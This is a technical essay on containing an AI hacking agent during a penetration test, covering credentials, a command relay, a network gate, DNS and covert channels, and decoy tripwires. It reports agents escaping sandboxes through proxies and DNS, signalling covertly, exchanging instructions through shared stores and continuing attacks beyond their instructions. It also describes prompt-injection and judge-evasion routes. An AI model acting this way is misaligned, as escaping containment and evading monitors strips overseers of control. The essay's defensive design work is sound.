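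The number of further requests is at most the request rate multiplied by the delay. At 5 requests per second, a self-contained token valid for 15 minutes allows up to 5 × 900 = 4,500 further requests. If the machines ask the issuer and keep each answer for 60 seconds, the maximum is 5 × 60 = 300. A cancellation at a random moment comes on average halfway through the interval, so the average numbers are 2,250 and 150.

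More frequent checks mean more traffic to the issuer. The table assumes a separate token for each of the 40 machines over 48 hours.

| Arrangement | Requests after cancellation, at most | Contacts with the issuer, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute tokens, checked locally | 4,500 | 7,680 |
| 1-minute tokens, checked locally | 300 | 115,200 |
| 15-minute tokens, status kept for 60 seconds | 300 | 122,880 |
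| 15-minute tokens, status checked for every request | Only those in progress | 871,680 |

Tokens that expire after one minute and status checks made every minute have almost the same effect, because either way the run can't continue for more than about a minute without the issuer.

That dependence is the main drawback. If the issuer is available 99.9 per cent of the time, it will be down for about three minutes in an average 48-hour period. The operator has to decide whether the machines will accept tokens they can't check during an outage. If they do, a cancellation made during the outage has no effect, and an agent that can make the issuer unreachable can keep its own access. If they don't, the test stops for three minutes, which hardly matters. Silverlock requires the shared control systems to refuse tokens they can't check. But if the client's customers log in through the same issuer,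 they will be locked out too, so the run should have its own issuer.

The calculation also starts from the moment of cancellation, but someone has to notice a problem first. A ten-minute delay, as before, adds 3,000 requests, which brings the total to 7,500 with the self-contained token and 3,300 with the status check. The status check is still a worthwhile improvement, but a proportionally much smaller one than 4,500 against 300 suggests. If someone copies a bearer token and uses it outside the gate, they can ignore the rate limit, so all these figures would be too low.

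### What the designs of 2026 propose and measure

Several designs published in 2026 build on these parts. Most of them exist only on paper.

Silverlock's reference architecture includes a worked example but no measurements. Its most distinctive part is the Trust Ratchet, which removes permissions from a run once the agent has read protected data. In the example, an agent collects a payment report, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary. The harness withholds the payment report until every enforcement point confirms that the routes to outside companies are closed. One ledger contains a planted instruction to send the account history to a supplier's support desk. The agent tries to send it, but the harness and the network both block the attempt, even though the original credential permitted contact with the support desk.

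This is a practical form of Schneider's rule against sending after reading. It would suit the 40-machine test fairly well. Once the agent has seen a customer's record, it could lose every output except the operator's dashboard. But its attacks also rely on sending requests to the machines, so the operator would have to decide whether to still allow those.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose giving the agent a few permanent permissions and charging it for the rest. Each extra permission has a power *w*. In their example *w* is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The agent holds extra permissions on leases of at most 60/*w* minutes, so it can read for an hour but write for only 20 minutes at a time. Meanwhile its budget drains at the rate

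ρ = s · Σ h·w, where s = 1/(1 − φ)

The sum covers all the extra permissions. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises if the agent keeps asking. The fraction φ measures how close the session has come to a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside world. A session with one of these three has φ = 1/3 and s = 1.5, and a session with two has s = 3. The issuer refuses the third, whatever remains in the budget. It also withdraws all the extra permissions when the budget runs out.

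In the authors' illustration, a hijacked coding agent asks to read one private repository after another. Its budget covers only eight, and the issuer refuses its attempts to publish anything. The illustration is a short simulation with parameters chosen to make this behaviour visible, and the authors say not to treat it as evidence. It is still unknown whether agents would respond sensibly to prices, but the issuer enforces the limits even if an agent ignores the prices.

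This scheme is a poor fit for a hacking agent. The agent reads untrusted pages, handles the client's data and sends requests that change things, so its ordinary work could involve all three parts of the forbidden combination. The operator would need a narrower definition, perhaps one that counts only channels leading away from the 40 machines. Parkinson and colleagues also acknowledge that their budget limits exposure rather than harm, since an agent can disclose a secret in seconds.

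In Ganesan's design, a separate program called the authenticator keeps a different key for each service in secure hardware. A named person signs a *mandate* that lists what the agent may do, and the authenticator signs only requests that the mandate allows. The harness, not the model, gives the authenticator each request's destination site, so a planted instruction can't make the agent obtain a signature for one site and use it at another.

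The authenticator also gives each service an *attestation*, signed evidence about how well the key is protected. Ganesan defines four levels, from level 0 for ordinary software keys to level 3 for keys in hardware that also isolates the agent's code. A service can set a rule such as "publishing requires level 2 and a person's approval". Ganesan has not built a full version. In his own judgement, based on incident reports, the design would have blocked three of five real incidents and contained the other two.

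The approvals may be the weak part. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93 per cent of its coding agent's permission prompts. This suggests that a rare bad request could easily be approved too, though it doesn't prove that the users were careless, because most of the prompts may have been harmless.

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, built and tested AEGIS, a system that monitors agents on shared scientific computers. The paper uses "attestation" in another sense, to mean signed evidence about what an agent does. A collector on each computer records the files an agent opens, the programs it starts and the connections it makes. Every second, the collector sends a signed bundle of these records to a central verifier, which compares them with the agent's permissions. Depending on the violation, AEGIS can slow the job, cut off its files, suspend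 it, or kill it and cancel its credentials.

The team staged four kinds of attack in which someone hijacks a properly authorised agent. AEGIS detected each kind in all three trials, after a median of about 500 milliseconds. That delay mostly reflects the settings, because each attack began halfway through a one-second interval. With ten-second intervals, the delay was five seconds. Before detection, the agents had typically sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, depending on the attack, which is very little data but enough to include a password.

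AEGIS raised no alarms over 42 harmless actions. With a sample that small, the real rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 7 per cent, even if the actions were independent and typical. They came from scientific work such as genomics and climate modelling, so they may not represent penetration testing, which routinely involves opening unfamiliar files. AEGIS also relies on the operating system's kernel and the job scheduler being sound, which may not hold if a hacking agent gains full control of the computer.

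### Where a valid signature is not enough

Key-bound tokens and well-chosen hash functions prevent an agent from forging a token or removing a restriction by editing text. That leaves only a few programs the agent could usefully attack or mislead, but those programs can fail even when every signature is valid.

The issuer may grant more permissions than the task needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in which 99.8 per cent had more permissions than they needed. Signing a credential confirms who issued it but does not correct excessive permissions. Templates help because a person can review one template more carefully than thousands of separate requests, but a mistake in a template affects every run that uses it.

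The machine that checks the token may also check too little. The test software in *From Capability to Assurance* validated its token correctly but still scanned a main target that the token did not cover. RFC 9449 leaves a similar gap on purpose. The signed statement omits the query part of the address, where many websites put the number of the requested record. Requests for record 5 and record 6 can therefore carry equally valid statements. Silverlock addresses this by having the harness freeze the complete request, get permission for that exact request, and send it unchanged.

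A broker is vulnerable to the *confused deputy* problem, in which someone gets a program to use its own authority on their behalf. Suppose the broker holds the password for test account 3 and also an administrator's password, which it used to create the test accounts. The agent asks it to fetch a page that only administrators can see. If the broker tries each password until one works, the agent gets the page without seeing the administrator's password. The broker should check each request against the agent's permissions, not its own, and use a credential that allows no more than those permissions do. Better still, it shouldn't have the administrator's password during the run.

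Ganesan describes a 2025 case in which an attacker exposed the contents of private repositories without forging or stealing a token. The attacker posted a malicious message in a public GitHub repository. A coding agent read the message, followed its instructions, and published the contents of its user's private repositories. The agent used its token as designed, but that one token covered every repository its user could reach.

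Hardware keys have the same problem. Ganesan's authenticator should sign only for programs it started, but he notes that most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature. His check therefore relies on software, and someone with administrator rights can defeat it. For a hacking agent, the authenticator should run on a computer that the agent's tools can reach only to request a signature.

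An operator can reduce these engineering problems by keeping the programs small and testing them. The next problem lies outside the issuing system.

### Credentials that the operator never issued

An expiry time limits only the credentials issued with one, and a hacking agent looks for others as part of its work. Parkinson and colleagues recognise that the issuer in their own design can measure only the authority it has granted, while security depends on everything the agent can cause. Their design assumes that every route passes through the issuer, which they call their most demanding assumption.

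Spare credentials are common. Ganesan cites a survey that found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets on public GitHub pages in 2025. Of these, 24,008 were in the configuration files of servers that connect agents to tools, and 2,117 of those still worked. In another 2025 attack, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer machines, partly by getting AI tools already installed there to search for them. At that rate, 40 machines would yield about 87 credentials. This is only a rough guide because developer machines probably hold more secrets than most, but even one administrator's password could be enough.

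An agent can also create credentials. If it gains administrator rights on machine 12, it can add an account or register a new login key, perhaps legitimately, to demonstrate a flaw. That access remains after the agent's own token expires at hour 48. The client should list the accounts and keys on each machine before and after the run, and a separate program should remove whatever is new.

The best response to both problems is to have each resource accept only credentials that the issuer created for the run. The client could configure its systems so that requests from the agent's network addresses need a key-bound token marked "PT-0417, run 1". Employees would log in as usual from other addresses. If the agent found an employee's password and tried to use it, the login would fail even if the password was correct. The agent couldn't make an acceptable token without the issuer's private key.

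Credentials that expire and work only for the task work best on the operator's own systems, such as the dashboard, the log store, the credential issuer and the account that pays for the servers. The operator controls how people log in to all of them and has no reason to accept old passwords. A found credential would also do the most damage there, because someone who can log in to the issuer can rewrite the limits.

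This is much harder on the 40 targets, because the client is paying to learn whether their logins are secure, and replacing those logins with a token check would hide any flaws. A gate in front of each machine could instead verify the run's token, remove it and forward the rest of the request, but the agent could still send a found password inside a request with a valid token. To stop that, the gate would have to recognise every way a website accepts a password, including ways the agent discovers during the test.

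Old equipment may accept only passwords. A broker can keep the issued password away from the agent, but the machine will still accept any other valid password. A rule about the agent's own addresses also doesn't cover requests the agent sends from other machines. Once the agent runs programs on machine 12, its requests to machine 13 come from machine 12's address and may look like ordinary internal traffic.

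Credentials for other companies' services are the hardest to control. A machine in the test might hold a key to the client's storage with a cloud provider, which doesn't know about the test and accepts any valid key. Before the run, the client could replace all such keys, if it knows where they are, or leave decoy credentials among them so that someone notices when the agent tries one. If the agent finds a real key that nobody knew about, the issuing system won't stop the login. The operator can prevent it only by blocking the agent's network access to the provider.

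## Controlling the agent's commands and network traffic

To keep an agent away from another company's service, the operator needs a control on the path between them. A *command relay* checks the commands that the agent sends over the *command channel*, which carries commands to the tools and results back. A network gate checks the tools' *egress*, the traffic that leaves the environment where the agent runs. The operator needs both checks because a single command can start a program that sends thousands of requests.

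### One command from proposal to log

The 40-machine test could use five computers besides the targets:

```
harness  →  relay  →  tool machine  →  gate  →  machine 12
              ↓                          ↓
              └─────→  log machine  ←────┘
```

The tool machine accepts commands only from the relay, and the gate forwards traffic only from the tool machine. The agent may gain full control of the tool machine, but it has no account on the relay, the gate or the log machine.

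At hour 20 the model asks to search the website on machine 12 for "invoice". The harness turns this into a structured record:

```
run:      PT-0417, run 1
command:  214,306
action:   submit form
target:   203.0.113.12, port 443
page:     /search
account:  test-03
content:  invoice
reason:   check whether results respect account permissions
```

The relay applies the manifest's scope rule. Forms are allowed on machine 12, the lease is valid and there is budget left, so the command passes. The relay sends the record and its decision to the log machine and forwards the command only after the log machine confirms. If no confirmation comes, the relay forwards nothing, because otherwise the agent could act unrecorded by overloading the log.

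The tool machine fills in the form and sends the request. The gate checks the address and the request rate, then forwards the request. The results come back the same way, and the relay logs them before passing them to the harness.

The relay would block the command if the target were machine 7, where the agent may only fetch pages. The manifest allows the agent to submit forms on machine 12, but closing an account could affect a customer, so the relay might hold a command for /account/close until a person had reviewed it.

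The relay and the gate can add entries to the log but can't change or delete them. A *hash chain* makes tampering easier to detect. For each new record rₙ, the log machine computes

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

where H is a hash function. Editing record 5 changes h₅ and every later value. An intruder who controlled the log machine could recompute the whole chain, so it should send its newest value to the client every minute. The intruder could then rewrite only about the last minute without detection, or 300 requests at the full rate.

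A log can also carry an attack, because it includes whatever the targets sent back, and a model that reads it may read planted instructions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a similar case. After staff posted a working malicious prompt in the company's chat system for discussion, someone pointed out that some internal agents read that chat. The team added a distinctive string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent had read it.

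### Holding an action or reviewing it afterwards

Holding a command can prevent harm, but someone or something then has to decide whether to allow it. If the relay held one request in a thousand for a person and each decision took five minutes, the decisions would take 72 hours, longer than the test. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, paid less attention to each permission prompt as the prompts piled up, and NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns of the same habit. Anthropic cut the number of prompts by 84 per cent by running the agent in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment where it could do routine work without asking.

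Reviewing actions afterwards doesn't slow the agent, but the agent keeps working until the review happens. OpenAI expanded such review after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to The Space Lab's *OpenAI Just Tightened AI Safeguards After the Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI aims to surface worrying activity within 30 minutes and estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. In the 40-machine test, 30 minutes would be enough time for 9,000 requests.

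An alert also has to lead to the agent being stopped. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that an OpenAI model under training gained limited internet access on 20 September. Monitoring flagged it in under 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it soon afterwards. But the automatic stop failed, and staff cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later. An agent making 5 requests a second would send 45,000 requests in two and a half hours.

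Later review is still useful because some problems appear only over many steps. For example, fetching one customer's record may be a fair test of machine 12, but fetching 10,000 is bulk theft. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures in a long-running model that earlier evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring access.

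An operator can combine the two approaches by holding actions that would be hard to reverse and reviewing the rest afterwards. The gateway in *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does both. It holds each proposed action until there is a decision to allow, block or defer it, and reviews the results separately. This review can't undo an action, but it can affect later decisions or lead the operator to stop the session.

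### Fixed rules and a second model

A fixed rule gives the same result every time, almost instantly, and an operator can read it in advance. It fails when someone has misjudged what a command can do. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about sandboxes, discusses an agent from the data company Snowflake that ran commands without approval because they were on a list of safe ones. The list relied on the false assumption that a command's name determined its effect. Willison distrusts all such lists. He prefers to assume that a command could do anything the program running it is allowed to do, and to limit that program from outside.

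A second language model can take the context into account, but it sometimes blocks harmless commands or approves ones it should block. Claude Code's *auto mode* uses a model to approve or block commands. Anthropic reports that this model blocks about 0.4 per cent of harmless commands and approves about 17 per cent of "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes further than its user wanted.

At those rates, 864,000 requests would produce about 3,500 false stops. If 20 of the requests were out of bounds, the checker would catch about 17 of them, so only about one stop in 200 would be justified. An out-of-bounds request would have a 17 per cent chance of getting through on a single attempt. With four independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through would be about 53 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent, since a checker may reject every version of one request and miss every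 version of another. Anthropic's figures come from a coding tool, and a penetration tester's normal commands look much more like attacks than a programmer's do, so false stops would probably be more common.

Wrongly blocking a command can also do harm. Willison describes a test in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code to start a malicious program. In a few runs the agent noticed and tried to end the program, but auto mode blocked the command. A relay should let the agent end programs it started without a model's approval.

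ClawSentry applies fixed rules first and uses a model only when the rules leave a case unclear. Models reviewed 13.8 per cent of the volume that the fixed rules handled, and the slowest reviewer, an agent that gathers evidence over several steps, handled 1.37 per cent. At the same rate, the 40-machine test would have needed about 119,000 model reviews. If each took two seconds, the relay would need at least two reviewers working in parallel.

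Wang and colleagues tested the gateway against malicious "skills", packages of instructions and code that an agent can install. Across five agents, it reduced the attack success rate from 33.5–49.7 per cent to 9.1–15.0 per cent. The agents still completed 98.7 per cent of tasks with harmless skills.

The gateway also records the capability and target of each action it refuses, such as deleting a particular file, so that it can recognise the same goal when the agent rewords the command or switches tools. A relay for an adaptive agent needs something like this. But the tests involved agents that an outsider had misled, and the design, like AEGIS, assumes that the operating system hasn't been compromised. A hacking agent could compromise it, so the operator should run the check on another computer.

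The judge is another possible target, because it reads text that the agent or a target machine may have written. Anthropic reports that, on one benchmark of planted instructions, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on the first attempt, but 5 to 6 per cent after 100 attempts that adapted to the earlier ones. ClawSentry gives its reviewing models read-only tools and leaves the decision to the gateway. A sensible further rule for the 40-machine test would let the judge refuse actions that the manifest permits, but never approve actions that the manifest forbids. An agent that fooled the judge would then still be limited to what the manifest permits.

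### Commands, traffic and reasoning

A judge can look at three sorts of evidence, and each leaves something out.

| Evidence | What it shows about the search on machine 12 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The command | The action, page, account and search term | What a program does once it is running |
| Network traffic | The address, port, size and time | The content, if the traffic is encrypted |
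| Stated reasoning | The purpose that the agent gives | Any purpose that it doesn't give |

If the agent writes a program and asks to run it, neither a rule nor a model that checks commands before release can reliably predict everything the program will do. The gate doesn't need to predict this, because it can refuse any traffic the program tries to send outside the scope.

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included a request to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude Code sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. A model that checked whether the action matched the user's wishes had no sign of an attack to detect, because the user had typed the request. A gate that refused unknown destinations would have blocked the transfer regardless of the reason for it.

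An agent's reasoning can give an earlier warning than its actions. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) quotes an OpenAI model that was stuck on its task and wrote "perhaps answer online" before it started looking for a way out. Another agent noted that attacking outside systems went beyond its instructions but carried on. A monitor reading this reasoning could have alerted someone before either agent acted.

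An agent can consider an action in its written reasoning without taking it, so stopping a run at every worrying sentence would interrupt a lot of harmless work. The reasoning may also omit the real reason for an action, and some model providers don't show customers all of it. A relay can reasonably use this reasoning to hold more commands, but it shouldn't release one because the agent wrote that the command was in scope.

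### Refusing network traffic by default

The manifest permits 40 of the about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses. A list of forbidden destinations would always be incomplete, so the gate should refuse anything the rules don't explicitly permit. NVIDIA's security testers list control of outgoing traffic as a mandatory measure for coding agents.

Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI now goes further with its most advanced models, training them without live internet access and giving them an "offline world" of saved web pages. A penetration test can't run offline, since the agent has to reach the 40 machines. But the operator can load software and manuals onto the tool machine before the run, so the agent doesn't need any other website.

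The rules should run on a computer that the agent can't administer. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an article by the head of a software company, describes a scale from 0 to 4 for the strength of such controls. A 0 means no enforcement. A 1 covers settings that a program can ignore, such as a request to send its traffic through a particular server. A 2 is software that the program can't bypass but an operator can reconfigure, and a 3 is a permanent rule in the operating system's core. A 4 is for structural limits. A tool machine whose only network cable leads to the gate would be an example.

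Many operators rely on a *virtual machine* instead, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes a finding from a test of a recent OpenAI model that an off-the-shelf virtual machine isn't enough to contain an agent skilled at hacking. In OpenAI's own tests, its agents also found ways out of virtual machines when the company set them to attack copies of its research systems.

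An agent that escapes its virtual machine may still be unable to reach the internet. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said that its testing agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This suggests that layers of control help, but the finding is OpenAI's own, and it doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit or that the monitors would detect. Diario TI adds that outside evaluators hadn't verified all the fixes. For the 40-machine test, the gate should therefore be a separate physical computer, not a program on the machine that hosts the agent.

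The operator's access to the gate needs the same protection. Willison has released sandboxes that let the user edit the list of permitted destinations while an agent is working. This is convenient, but anyone who can open the editing page can change where the agent may connect. The gate's settings should be on a network that the tool machine can't reach.

### Name lookups as traffic

Before a program can contact shop.example.com, it usually gets the site's network address from a *resolver*, a server that translates names into addresses. Each lookup sends text to another computer and brings text back. If the resolver forwards unfamiliar names to the internet, the agent can communicate with the outside even though the gate blocks every website. Operators often leave lookups open because they seem like preparation for communication rather than communication itself.

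This mistake made OpenAI's September incident possible. The company had removed ordinary internet access, but its resolver still forwarded DNS lookups, and the model used them to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI later restricted lookups to approved names and record types, and added blocks in two independent layers.

The example manifest lists its targets by address, so the gate can answer DNS lookups from a short fixed table without forwarding any. A test that covers every subdomain of example.com is harder to control because the agent has to look up names that weren't listed in advance. The gate could send those lookups only to the client's own name server and count them towards the request budget.

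### What a permitted service brings with it

A list of permitted destinations controls which services the agent may contact, but each service may offer much more than the agent needs. Anthropic learned this from Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that runs code in a virtual machine. The machine could contact Anthropic's own service, which the product needs. An outside researcher showed that instructions hidden in a file could make the agent upload a user's documents to somebody else's account on that service. The traffic passed because the destination was on the list, and the designers had assumed that listing it would allow only the use they intended.

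Anthropic now describes such a list as a grant of capabilities, because it permits everything the service can do. The company fixed the problem with a checkpoint that passes only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session credential. The checkpoint runs inside the virtual machine, where it can identify requests that originate there. That placement is reasonable for an office assistant that might be misled, but a hacking agent might take control of the virtual machine and the checkpoint with it. A checkpoint outside the virtual machine, on its only route out, would be safer and could also identify where the traffic came from.

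An agent can exploit flaws in a service it is allowed to contact. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents could contact only a package proxy, a server that fetches software from the internet on request. The agents found flaws in the proxy and used them to gain its internet access. GitLab, which sells software development tools, concludes that an agent that can take over a permitted service can reach whatever that service can reach.

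If D is the set of permitted destinations, C is the subset that the agent can take over and R(s) is everything that service *s* can contact, the agent's real reach is

R = D ∪ ⋃ R(s), taken over every s in C.

The gate's list contains only D. If the agent takes over machine 12, and machine 12 can contact the payroll server, the agent can reach payroll even though the manifest forbids it. If the agent can also take over a system that machine 12 contacts, it can reach whatever that system contacts, and so on.

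The Japanese version of GitLab's article, *サンドボックスの閉鎖性は、AIエージェントが到達できる範囲で決まる*, recommends treating any service an untrusted program can reach as if it were open to the whole internet. It advises operators to patch the service promptly, block the functions its clients never use, and limit the service's own connections. A package proxy, for example, needs to contact only the software registries it serves. GitLab also recommends watching for unusual traffic, which is fairly easy to spot on a package proxy because it normally handles short, small downloads.

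The relay and gate are permitted services too. In Anthropic's experience, widely used virtual machines and system filters held up, while the parts its engineers had written themselves failed. A relay for a particular manifest has to be partly custom software, but the operator can use a standard firewall for the gate so that a mistake in the relay doesn't also open the network.

### Channels that nobody meant to provide

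In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to keep it from passing the data to anyone else. Blocking files and messages isn't enough, because the program might encode some of the data in any usage bill its owner receives.

Lampson also identified *covert channels*, which were never meant to carry information. A program can make a computer busy and then idle in a pattern, and another program on the same computer can detect the pattern by measuring how long its own work takes. A monitor that checks messages misses this because the programs don't send any. Engadget reports a modern case from OpenAI's testing, in which agents signalled to each other through the timing of a processor's memory.

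Lampson's strictest remedy was total isolation, in which the confined program may not call any other program. A penetration test can't work that way, but giving each agent separate hardware removes many of the shared parts. An operator can also try to slow the remaining channels, which protects bulk data much better than short secrets. At one bit a second, a gigabyte of customer records would take about 254 years to leak, while a 256-bit key would take a little over four minutes.

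### Separate agents that share a service

Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that isolating each agent's computer doesn't isolate the agents if they can all write to the same service. His main evidence comes from OpenAI's package proxy, where agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared store. Those instructions changed what the recipients did. Redwood Research, which investigated the incident, counted roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

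The argument depends on how language models handle text. An ordinary program usually treats text in a shared store as data, but an agent may act on it and then copy it somewhere else. Green points out that acting on text and copying it are the two halves of a *worm*, a program that spreads by itself from one computer to the next. He suggests that email, chat systems and shared documents could play the same role for personal agents that the package store played for OpenAI's agents.

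There is strong evidence that a shared service can connect isolated agents, because this has already happened. The evidence that a worm could spread between them is weaker. Green cites OpenAI findings that models will pass on instructions that copy themselves, but notes that nobody has seen this outside a laboratory. If each copy reaches *k* agents and a fraction *p* of them pass on one further copy, the instructions keep spreading only while *k* × *p* is greater than 1. For example, if each copy reaches 20 agents, more than 5 per cent of them must pass it on.

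Suppose the operator splits the 40-machine test among four agents with ten machines each. Even in separate sandboxes, the agents can communicate if they can all write to and read from one dashboard. The dashboard should accept each agent's reports without showing them to the others, and each agent should have its own read-only copy of any software store. If the agents need to cooperate, they can send messages through the relay, which logs them.

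Agents can still pass information to each other through the target machines. An agent testing machine 12 may store text in a customer database that also supplies pages on machine 25, where another agent reads it. The client may not be able to separate the two machines without breaking the system under test. The operator should therefore set limits for the four agents as a group. If one agent has read customer records and another is allowed to send data to an outside service, together they can leak the records even though neither could alone.

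### What the relay and gate miss

Once the agent runs a program on machine 12, the relay has recorded the command that started it, and the gate can still check traffic between machine 12 and the tool machine. Neither can check what machine 12 sends to machine 13, because that traffic doesn't pass through them. To control that traffic, the client would need a second gate inside its own network, or rules on each target that limit which other machines it may contact.

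The problem is worse when the captured machine belongs to someone else. In the July incident, an OpenAI agent ran code on computers at the hosting company Modal. Modal's technology chief, quoted by Willison, said a customer had left them open for anyone on the internet to use. OpenAI's gate couldn't limit what those computers sent. The relay can reduce the risk by holding any command that would install or start software on a target, but it may not recognise every such command, especially when the agent has found a new flaw.

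Harm through permitted commands is even harder to prevent. Submitting a form on machine 12 is in scope, but one form may cancel a real customer's order or send an email to every customer. The relay has the form's content but may not be able to predict what the website will do with it. Anthropic similarly points out that when an agent follows planted instructions, the log records only a successful, authorised call. The client can reduce this risk by running the test on a copy of the website with invented customers. If the test has to use the live site, someone who knows it well should decide in advance which forms the relay will hold.

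## Placing tripwires and deciding what they trigger

The credential issuer, the relay and the gate all miss some actions, such as a program on machine 12 using a forgotten cloud key. A *tripwire* gives the operator another chance to notice them. It is a monitored resource or threshold that no authorised action should touch, and touching it raises an alarm or stops the run. For example, the client may plant a false key on machine 12. An agent that collects every key on the machine may collect the false one too, and trying to use it sets off the alarm.

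Security teams have used decoys like these against human intruders for more than twenty years. *PHANTOM* (2026), a design for generating them, credits Lance Spitzner with defining four kinds: fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials. A later idea was to put false passwords, called honeywords, in a password database. A thief who steals and cracks the database can't tell which passwords are real, and a login with a honeyword alerts the server.

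### What a touch proves

Decoys are only some of the tripwires available for the 40-machine test.

| Tripwire | Where it sits | Who watches it | What a touch proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy credential | In a file or database on a target | The system that the credential appears to open | Someone tried to use a copy |
| Decoy machine or file | On the client's network, near the targets | The decoy machine, or monitoring software beside the file | Something connected to it or opened it |
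| Forbidden destination | Anywhere outside the scope | The gate | A program tried to connect there |
| Unusual volume | On the path to the targets | The relay and the gate | A count passed its threshold |
| Change of privilege | On the tool machine | Monitoring software that reports to the log machine | A program gained rights that the run doesn't need |
| Loss of logging | On the log machine | A timer in the control plane | Expected records didn't arrive |

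None of these proves what the agent intended. A backup program may open a decoy file, and a redirect may send a well-behaved agent to a forbidden address.

A decoy credential should raise the alarm only when an agent tries to log in with it. Reading it is fine, because the agent's job includes finding and reporting passwords. If the client has permitted the use of found passwords on the 40 machines, the decoy should appear to open something forbidden, such as the payroll server. Planting a different decoy credential on each machine also helps, because a login then shows which machine the credential came from. It doesn't show which agent used it, since agents can share notes.

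An operator can also plant decoys in the text the model reads. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) keeps the real credentials in the software that runs the tools and gives the model only false ones, so normal work never needs a decoy. This would work well with a credential broker. The paper's detection covers what the agent writes but not credentials passed in tool-call arguments, which is how a hacking agent would normally use them. *AgentLSD* (2026), which tests security agents on contaminated tasks, looks for decoys in web addresses, query parameters, headers and cookies. A relay could check the same places.

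A decoy machine can detect traffic that the gate never carries. If the client adds a forty-first machine that nobody uses, a connection to it from machine 12 suggests that something on machine 12 is exploring the network.

The gate already blocks forbidden destinations, so using them as tripwires takes almost no extra work. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) confined an attacking agent to an internal network and logged every attempt to connect elsewhere. They discarded one run because the agent's tool had tried to fetch something from an outside site, even though the network blocked the request. But several runs shared one network connection, and the team couldn't always tell which run a stray request came from. Each agent in the 40-machine test should therefore have its own tool machine.

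The volume of failed requests is weaker evidence. The same team treated five "page not found" replies within 20 requests as suspicious, but a harmless program that only followed links met that threshold in two of 117 runs because one website had broken links. Penetration testers also get such replies all the time.

Gaining administrator rights on machine 12 may be the purpose of the test, so the privilege tripwire belongs on the tool machine. An agent with full control of the tool machine could silence the monitoring software, so a loss of logging needs its own alarm. If the software sends a signal every second and the timer raises the alarm after ten missing signals, an agent making 5 requests a second could send up to 50 before the alarm. Logging may have stopped only because a disk is full, but the operator still can't tell what the agent is doing.

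### Bait beside the route and on it

The usual argument for decoys is that legitimate users never touch them. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested decoys on agents that attacked a small mock records service. An agent succeeded if it exported the records, which required a valid key.

At first the service leaked its real key through a debugging page. Ghifiardi added a backup file containing a false key and an old internal interface that led nowhere. The service was set to end any session that used the false key or touched decoys 12 times. A model with 9.7 billion parameters, small by current standards, ignored all the decoys and exported the records in six requests. It did the same when the old interface produced endless pages. In a session with no decoys, the model found the real key but tried the wrong export addresses until its time ran out. One session per condition is too few to show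 how often decoys work, but these sessions show that an agent with a working route may never look at a decoy beside it.

Ghifiardi then moved the bait onto the route by changing what the debugging page returned. A 4-billion-parameter model attacked each version 20 times.

| Debugging page | Successful exports | Agents cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| No longer exists | 0 of 20 | 0 |
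| Returns a false key | 0 of 20 | 19 |

The drop from 20 to 0 is very unlikely to be chance. If each of the 20 matched pairs of sessions were equally likely to favour either version, all 20 would favour the same version about once in 524,288 experiments. Removing the page prevented as many exports as baiting it, but the bait also identified the attacking agent and cut it off in all but one session. In that session, the agent read the false key but presented a different one and then ran out of turns.

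The task told the agent where to look and where to export, and each session allowed only 8 requests and 90 seconds. The experiment therefore measures what an agent does with a weakness it already knows about. Even for this model, the true success rate could be as high as about 16 per cent, given no successes in 20 sessions.

A separate test on a cloud server measured how quickly an alarm took effect. A scripted attacker with a valid key logged in to a decoy service. The gateway refused the attacker's next export at most 303 milliseconds after that login began, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. An earlier version took at most 266 milliseconds. Each figure is a single measurement, taken without load testing. The gateway also rejected forged and repeated alarms. Otherwise, an agent could fake an alarm to get somebody else cut off.

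Ghifiardi also ran groups of agents with different roles. In one engagement, the gateway cut off three agents 39, 54 and 59 seconds after serving them the bait, and it denied 58 of their later requests. The other agents kept their access. The gateway acted as soon as an agent used the false key, so those times mostly reflect how long the agents took to use it. No agent exported any records, but the defence was not the only reason, because all 90 export attempts went to an address that didn't exist. Restrictions in one agent's own harness also blocked 19 of its 40 calls. In another engagement, six agents shared one computer and completed about five turns each before a time limit ended the run, and the gateway cut off none of them.

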